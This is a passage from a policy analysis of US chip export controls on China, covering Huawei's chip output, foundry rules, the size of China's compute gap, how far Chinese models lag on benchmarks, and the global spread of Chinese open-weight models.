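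| McGuire, middle case | 320,000 | 650,000 | 1.0 million |
| McGuire, high case | 630,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only from 2026 | about 580,000 | 200,000–240,000 | – |
| Epoch, all memory | up to 630,000 | 880,000 | – |
| Epoch, Chinese HBM only | – | 120,000 | more than in 2026, less than 1 million |

The Commerce Department's figure is for all Chinese companies and the others are for Huawei. Epoch's last entry is a range because it expects just under 1 million in 2028.

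Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ mainly because of memory. Patel and colleagues predicted that output would fall that year as Huawei's foreign HBM ran out, whereas Epoch estimates that it nearly doubled. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's figure of 240,000. The gap in total output comes from leftover and smuggled HBM, and from the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. They may have been right, but they underestimated how many chips with such memory Huawei would make.

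The 2025 estimates differ for another reason. McGuire says SemiAnalysis, where Patel works, forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own report gives 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026, so McGuire seems to have the wrong year or an older forecast. He calls 800,000 an aggressive assumption, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch both now treat it as roughly the actual figure for 2025.

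How much computing power Huawei produces in 2027 also depends on which chips it makes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the 960, forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei says the 960 will be twice as powerful as the 950, which would put it level with the H200 on TPP. If half of the chips in McGuire's middle case for 2027 were 960s, the total would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million. But a 960 needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, as much as three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and those three would together have 50% more arithmetic power than one 960. So while HBM supply limits production, making 960s wouldn't necessarily increase total computing power.

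Other Chinese designers add to these numbers but compete for the same supplies. Cambricon, the best known, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026 and needs SMIC wafers and HBM to do it, according to Tom's Hardware. If all 500,000 were Siyuan 590s, which McGuire rates at 80% of an A100, they would add about 125,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chips from TSMC and Samsung

Chinese designers can avoid SMIC's limits by having a foreign foundry make their chips. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of the export controls. Epoch says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

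TSMC could make this mistake because a foundry knows the design and the customer's name, but not necessarily who will use the chip. In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due-diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that a processor is a controlled AI chip if it is made with a 16-nanometre process or better and meets certain transistor-count criteria. The foundry could originally overcome this presumption in two main ways. Either the designer was on a US list of approved companies, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an A100 has 54 billion). A transistor count is harder to fake than a customer's performance claims.

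Under the November 2026 rule, most Chinese designers can no longer use the second way out. Designers from China and other listed countries, or with a parent there, can now overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved or authorised them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The approved list includes Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

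According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, two people familiar with the matter said TSMC had told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer got a US licence. Chinese designers could generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules.

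Samsung reportedly suspended some deliveries too. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times, names Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance as Samsung customers, but it isn't clear whether their orders were suspended. The rule also affects phone chips that TSMC makes for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expected the United States to license those chips after delays.

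Nobody has published how many AI chips China was getting this way. If the designers followed the January 2025 rule, each chip was fairly weak, but making it used none of SMIC's capacity. The Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC will now compete with Huawei and Cambricon for SMIC's wafers. Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC could concentrate on AI chips partly because other Chinese companies had their phone chips made at TSMC. If BIS also refused licences for phone chips, demand for SMIC's capacity would rise further.

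### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls force China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected, and there is some evidence for this. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Before October 2022, those companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's software.

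The usual reply to critics is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. This weakens the critics' case but doesn't defeat it, because a government can want an industry for years without getting its companies to buy the products. Huawei's chip effort also owes a lot to American pressure, since the company lost access to TSMC in 2020. But Beijing's limits on H200 imports show that it is willing to create demand for Chinese chips even when Washington allows the sale of American ones.

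HBM supply, not demand, now limits Chinese production. Prices are rising, and Peddie reports that Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips. More orders wouldn't help, because CXMT doesn't yet know how to make HBM in volume. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could produce, compared with 300,000 using Chinese HBM. The 5 million is a theoretical maximum, but the gap is large enough that the HBM controls almost certainly reduced Huawei's output by more than the extra demand raised it. Beijing asked Washington to relax these controls in trade talks, which suggests the same.

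The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. High prices and guaranteed customers help pay for Chinese memory, tools and software that will take years to mature. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have historically had limited long-run success in stopping technology from spreading. They could still work for a decade, which could matter a great deal if AI advances quickly.

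Restrictions on Nvidia's chips create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on HBM and lithography machines limit what Huawei can sell them. Restricting lithography machines also creates customers for Chinese toolmakers, but a new lithography machine takes much longer to develop than a new AI chip.

In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, China greatly expands its HBM production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's estimated 2026 output, but less than the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

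## How far behind is China, and how much of that is due to the controls?

Chinese companies have between a seventh and a fifth as much AI computing power as American ones, but their best models are only about four to eight months behind. If computing power alone decided how good a model was, those models would be a year or more behind. The controls almost certainly cause part of the gap in computing power, but it is much less clear how much of the lag in models they cause.

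### The gap in computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so a server that ByteDance rents in Malaysia doesn't count toward China's share.

ChinaTalk instead estimated in spring 2026 how much Chinese companies could use, wherever it was:

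| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents then in the world. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China would need to train and run its models, gives nearly the same number. This agreement makes the total slightly more credible, but both estimates are rough and could match by chance.

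The figure for smuggled chips may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and Epoch thinks that 10% to 80% of smuggling comes to light. Epoch also assumes that smugglers moved more Blackwells than ChinaTalk assumes, and each B200 counts as more than two H100s.

Estimates of how many chips China rents vary even more. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely. The high end is hard to believe because it would be nearly half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies could settle the question, but they don't publish the figure.

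The Chinese government's own count is lower. It reported capacity equal to about 800,000 H100s at 16 bits as of June 2025, based on the figure in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). That count presumably leaves out chips rented abroad.

For training a frontier model, the national total matters less than how many chips one developer can connect in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. That is 7% of the total at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million there.

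The largest American data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so by this measure China is two years behind. It is also falling further behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, but calculates that the capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months. China could have larger sites that outsiders have not identified, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds.

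### The lag in models

The lag in models is much shorter. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. By that index, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test Chinese models. The table gives their results alongside Epoch's.

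| Measure | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, since 2023 | Best Chinese model at the time | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch's index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight model at the time | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own results, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 2 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
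| CAISI, July 2026, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, developed GLM-5.2. The UK AISI figures are as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which adds that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but the strongest ones in the summer of 2026 were.

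A gap in scores is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI reports that the average gap behind that four-month lag is 8 points. It calculates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch also compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

The figures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. A Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the lag is shorter when counted from the release of the stronger American model than from the release of the weaker one. Fitting a smooth line through the American releases avoids this problem.

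The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index that month. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies had released new models in the meantime.

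### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks on which V4-Pro appeared to be two months behind. CAISI committed to its own set before it saw the results, and put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The results for individual tests in CAISI (2026) show where the difference comes from:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
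| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4-Pro nearly keeps up on the first three tests and does badly on the others. One explanation is that developers train their models towards well-known public tests, either on purpose or because the questions end up in the training text. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the hacking test is public too. Another explanation is that the mathematics test has become too easy. When both models score above 95%, the test can't show much difference between them.

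CAISI combines the tests with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It looks for the ability and difficulty scores that best fit the results, using this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4-Pro's ability score is 800 and GPT-5.5's is 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. That is a big difference in practice, especially for long jobs where one failed step can ruin the rest.

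GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4-Pro and did better overall. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored only 42% on PortBench, no better than V4-Pro and well below the 61% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as almost equal to Opus 4.8's.

Kimi K3's results are even more uneven. It topped the coding vote on Arena, but a week later it did much worse than the best American models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

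Lags counted from release dates also miss any stronger models that American companies have built and not released.

CAISI may overstate the lag, too. It belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while a chart from the independent company Artificial Analysis shows it staying about the same. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the July tests, so the gap in hacking ability would be smaller for ordinary customers than CAISI reports.

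On balance, seven or eight months is a better guess than four for difficult work that a model hasn't specifically trained for.

### Why isn't the lag longer?

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Suppose it grows fivefold and a Chinese developer has a tenth as much computing power as its American rival. The Chinese developer can then do today what the American could do t years ago, where 5^t = 10:

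t = ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

Changing the assumptions changes the answer, but not by enough to solve the puzzle. The last column covers the possibility that training runs can now grow only as fast as the supply of chips. It uses 2.5, Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in the computing power of new AI chips since 2024.

| American advantage in computing power | Lag if training runs grow 5-fold a year | Lag if they grow 2.5-fold a year |
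|---|---|---|
| 5 times (ChinaTalk's total for China) | 12 months | 21 months |
| 7.2 times (Epoch's national shares) | 15 months | 26 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 30 months |
| 14 times (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 20 months | 35 months |

At fivefold growth per year, a seven-month lag would correspond to an American advantage of only 2.6 times (5^(7/12) = 2.6). If the real advantage is tenfold, something else must make up for the remaining factor of about four.

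Better methods are probably the main reason China's lag is shorter than the gap in computing power alone implies. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, and a follower can use this year's methods to reach last year's level. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, roughly in line with published estimates. If the frontier's computing power also grows fivefold a year, its effective computing power grows fifteenfold. Chinese developers with a tenth of the frontier's computing power would then lag by ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years, or about ten months, if they learned the methods immediately. If they learned them six months late, the lag would be about 13 months. Followers also run fewer failed experiments, because they can see which approaches have worked.

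Distillation shortens the lag further. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model does so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns less about tasks that the original model refuses to do. But training towards popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so test results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

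Undeclared chips could explain the whole puzzle, but only if there are many of them. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, Chinese companies have 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The United States has about 14.4 million if it holds 72% of the same world total. The ratio would then be three to one, and the predicted lag would be eight months. The Chinese total would still be divided among many companies. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips is about what one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

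The final explanation is that a training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. At 40% efficiency, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do the main training of V4-Pro in under three hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a day. Nobody could connect them all, but Horinger alone could do the larger run in about five weeks if its Ascends worked as efficiently as H100s. A developer with priority access to scarce chips can therefore still train a strong model. The shortage mostly limits serving customers, reinforcement learning and experiments that may fail. ChinaTalk estimates that serving businesses uses more of China's computing power than any other category of inference.

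The ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power is a poor guide to the gap between individual companies. Most of the world's AI computing power is used by organizations other than the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI could be much larger or smaller than the gap between their countries.

If these explanations are right, a Chinese developer can follow closely but not overtake. Copying a known method takes little computing, but finding a new one takes many experiments, and a company short of chips cuts experiments first.

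### What Chinese executives say

Chinese developers mostly say that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

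Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put enormous computing power into research on its next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet customers' demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. Tencent also admitted in November that the new rental rule would slow its next model.

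These executives have some reason to exaggerate. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model, and complaining about it may persuade Beijing to let in more imports. But Lin's account matches the arithmetic above, in which a shortage limits experiments and service to customers before it limits the final training run.

The people who say China has enough computing power have clearer conflicts of interest. An executive at Huawei, which sells substitutes for American chips, claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Jensen Huang, who wants to sell Nvidia's chips to China, has argued that China already has enough to build frontier AI and could use more of its weaker chips, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts.

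### How long do controls take to have an effect?

Chips keep working for years after a government bans them. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after BIS restricted the H800s it was trained on. Chinese customers bought A800s and H800s worth about 155,000 H100-equivalents while those chips were legal, by ChinaTalk's count. No single data centre had that many until early 2025. Colossus 2 now has more than seven times as many.

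The old chips quickly become less useful for frontier training because the largest training runs keep growing. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a cluster that could handle one in late 2023 could do a fifth of one in late 2024 and less than a hundredth of one in late 2026.

ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes Chinese data centres sitting idle in early 2025, after many companies that had rushed to build their own models in 2023 gave up. Chinese media expected the surplus to end by the middle of that year. The surplus means that the full effect of the controls can't have started before about 2025. It doesn't show that the controls were failing, because some companies could be short of good, well-connected clusters while other companies' chips sat unused.

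McGuire expects the shortage to get worse, because China's demand for computing power is growing exponentially. Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most measurements don't show the lag growing yet. UK AISI found that it had shrunk since 2025, Artificial Analysis found it steady, and CAISI found it growing. Smuggled and rented chips may have hidden the effect of the shortage, and the rule that restricts renting is only weeks old.

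### Controls, or money?

China's lag isn't necessarily due to the controls just because it appeared while they were in force. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises a Stanford report. Companies with a tenth of the revenue would have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. China has 10% to 14% of the world's computing power, which is about what a sceptic of the controls would predict from revenue alone.

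But revenue is partly a result of the shortage, because a company without enough chips can't serve more customers, and a weaker model sells for less. Chinese companies have also shown that they would buy more. They asked to buy 3.4 million chips through Nvidia and AMD in six months, which would cost about $99 billion at $29,000 each. Some of those requests may not have been serious, since making them was free. The price in mainland China is stronger evidence, because companies short of money don't pay three times the old price for an H200 server.

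One way to measure how much the controls restrict buyers is to compare the price of the same server in Shanghai and Singapore. If Chinese companies were buying few servers only because they lacked money or demand, the prices would be close. But Beijing has also been limiting imports, so a higher price in Shanghai could be due to either government's restrictions, or both.

France and Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips, but their models are further behind than China's, so access to chips is evidently not enough. However, China has more AI engineers and larger technology companies than either country, so the comparison is little help in estimating how well China would do with the same access.

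Comparing Zhipu with its Chinese competitors shows only what the Entity List added to the chip controls, because none of them could legally import the best chips. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and 17 months later the company released what CAISI considered probably the best open-weight model in the world, so the listing evidently didn't cripple it.

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate in chips and cloud computing, China leads in energy, and the two sides are level in models. Their assessment is more evidence that a lead in chips produces only a small lead in models. It doesn't show what China's models would be like without the controls, and nobody seems to have published a study that separates the effect of the controls from the effects of capital, talent and demand.

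The restriction on renting offers the best chance so far to measure the controls' effect. Some Chinese developers depended heavily on rented Nvidia chips, while others had already moved more of their work to domestic ones. If the controls matter, the developers that relied on renting should fall behind the others in 2027. To check this, researchers would need to know how much each company had rented and use tests that developers can't train for. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret because the United States is also cracking down on distillation, which could slow both groups or hit one harder than the other.

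## What do open-weight models change?

A Chinese developer needs controlled chips to train a strong model, but anyone with suitable hardware can run the model once its weights are public. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, companies in Seoul and Seattle could run it on Nvidia chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy. Chip controls therefore limit how many copies of a published model Chinese companies can run and how soon they can train a successor, but not who has the model.

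### One copy or a million

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored as 4-bit numbers, so it takes up a little over 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is too much for a server with eight H200s but would fit on one with eight B300s.

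The first user needs a whole server, but further users cost little because they share it. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second with V3, across all its users. V4-Pro needs about a third more operations per token, so the table uses an assumed rate of 10,000 tokens a second for a busy H200 server, along with the earlier price of $300,000 per server.

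| Use of V4-Pro | Tokens per second at the busiest time | H200s | Cost of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 8 | $300,000 |
| A million people a day | 350,000 | 280 | $10.5 million |
| A million agents running nonstop | 50 million | 40,000 | $1.5 billion |

The second row assumes 10,000 tokens per person per day and a peak of three times the average. The third row assumes 50 tokens a second for each agent, which is a model that works through a long task on its own, using other software. Both rows leave out the extra chips needed to read prompts and documents, and agents could need many of these.

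A Chinese company could rent the 280 chips at one foreign data centre without a US licence, because they are well under the November rule's threshold. Running a million agents would take more than 50 times as many chips as the rule allows without a licence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a downloaded one. The eight-chip server that can run V4-Pro would take about 97 years to repeat the model's main training.

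Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples, needs far less computing power. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives two examples from American allies and partners. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

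Chinese factories can use these models too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that chip controls are poorly suited to slowing this use, which produces industrial data that foreign competitors don't have. A factory may need only a few servers to check parts for defects, but a manufacturer that wanted thousands of AI agents to design its products would compete with everyone else in China for scarce chips.

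### Who uses Chinese models?

Chinese models have a large share of open-weight use, but the size of that share depends on the measure:

| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Hugging Face | Spring 2026 report | 41% |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | 50% |
| New models from South Korean developers | January–August 2026 | 49% |
| Scientific papers that use one family of models | January–June 2026 | 27% |

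Hugging Face is the main website for publishing open-weight models. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads there, more than American models. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times. The figures for individual model families are even less reliable. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. A later article in the same newspaper describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total. If that is right, the comparison exaggerates Qwen's lead.

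OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 87 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in one week, and American models 19 trillion. The article doesn't identify the models that processed the rest. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of the tokens OpenRouter's American users requested in August came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

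These numbers leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. They also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. Estimates of past growth are also uncertain. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, estimates that Chinese models handled 30% of the world's AI workloads by the end of 2025, whereas CNBC found that they had 6–13% of OpenRouter's use in February 2026.

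The South Korean figure comes from a study of 1,845 models that local accounts published on Hugging Face. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* reports that only 1.2% of these accounts' models were built on Chinese models in 2023. The study is good evidence of what developers like to experiment with, but many published models have hardly any users.

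*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of scientific papers, has the most careful method. Dunivin searched about 21 million articles for the names of AI models. One classifier checked whether an ambiguous name, such as Gemini, meant the model. Another identified whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it, and was right about 89% of the time in testing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

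Papers that use only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, including 22% that used Qwen. The share using OpenAI's GPT models had fallen from 81% in 2023 to 44%. But much of the growth in the use of Chinese models came from researchers in China. After statistical adjustment, 37% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones.

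Some American companies use Chinese models in their products. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for seven months and published their findings on 20 November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support and that DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. These cases don't show how common such use is, because there are only three and the committees chose companies that were already known or likely users.

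### How much cheaper are they?

American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, Uren writes in his account of the House report. Anthropic's prices per million output tokens range from $5 for Haiku 4.5 to $50 for its most expensive model, with recent Opus models at $25, according to 龙.

The savings per finished task can be much smaller than the savings per token, though. In the South Korean study, output prices differed 34-fold, but the cost of completing a whole benchmark differed only about fourfold. A cheaper model loses much of its price advantage if it needs several times as many tokens to reach an answer.

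Running a downloaded model also costs money. At $2.80 per chip per hour, the rental rate for an H100 given earlier, a server with eight chips costs $22.40 an hour. If it generates 10,000 tokens a second the whole time, a million tokens cost about $0.62. If it is busy only a tenth of the time, they cost about $6.20, which is more than Haiku's price. Companies with steady, heavy use therefore gain the most from running their own copy. Others can buy access from hosting companies, which compete with each other because they can all offer the same weights.

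Many companies now use an expensive model only when they need one. The bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and that sending simple tasks to cheaper models was one of the main methods.

### Why give the weights away?

Publishing a model's weights helps a company that few foreign customers know or trust. Customers can test the model on their own servers without sending data to China, and nobody can later switch off their downloaded copy. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), openness has won Chinese developers worldwide adoption but cost them revenue.

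The chip shortage reduces that cost. A company that already struggles to serve its Chinese customers couldn't serve many Americans, so it gives up little by letting American hosting companies serve them on their own Nvidia chips. In return, it gains a reputation that helps it raise money and hire engineers, and outside developers write software for its models. DeepSeek's large price rise in August 2026 fits this explanation, since a company with spare capacity would have had less reason to raise prices.

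Chip scarcity can't be the only reason labs publish their models' weights, because Meta published its Llama models while it was buying as many chips as it wanted. Competition also matters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success.

The House committees give a more political explanation, describing open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They note that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investment funds and subsidised computing help developers bear their losses. This is good evidence that the government approves of open release, but companies may have begun it for their own reasons. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set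 up a $5 billion programme to remove, but dependence on models would work differently. Replacing a model can take months of testing, but it requires no physical work on network towers. The old model also keeps working in the meantime, so China's leverage would come mainly from withholding the next version.

### Is China closing its models?

Some companies have begun to limit access to their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

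Beijing may restrict releases too. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed requiring an export licence for a model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any of these tests:

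- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation, which could measure anything from overall performance to training efficiency.

When ChinaTalk analysed the draft, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test; the largest had used about a fifth of the computing required. But Kimi K3 and three other models exceed 2 trillion parameters. The draft would not cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. Until then, companies must register certain technology exports with the ministry, though it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as such an export.

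China's draft export rule does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. The public consultation ends on 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If the rule covers new releases, foreign customers could use the best Chinese models only on computing power that the developer supplies. The American chip controls make that computing power scarce, so the rule would make them more effective.

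Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that Beijing has decided how to balance its aims. In his July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply. The wording supports that reading, because the top-ten test is broad enough to let the ministry stop almost any model it wants to and approve the rest.

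### What the Chinese military wants to buy

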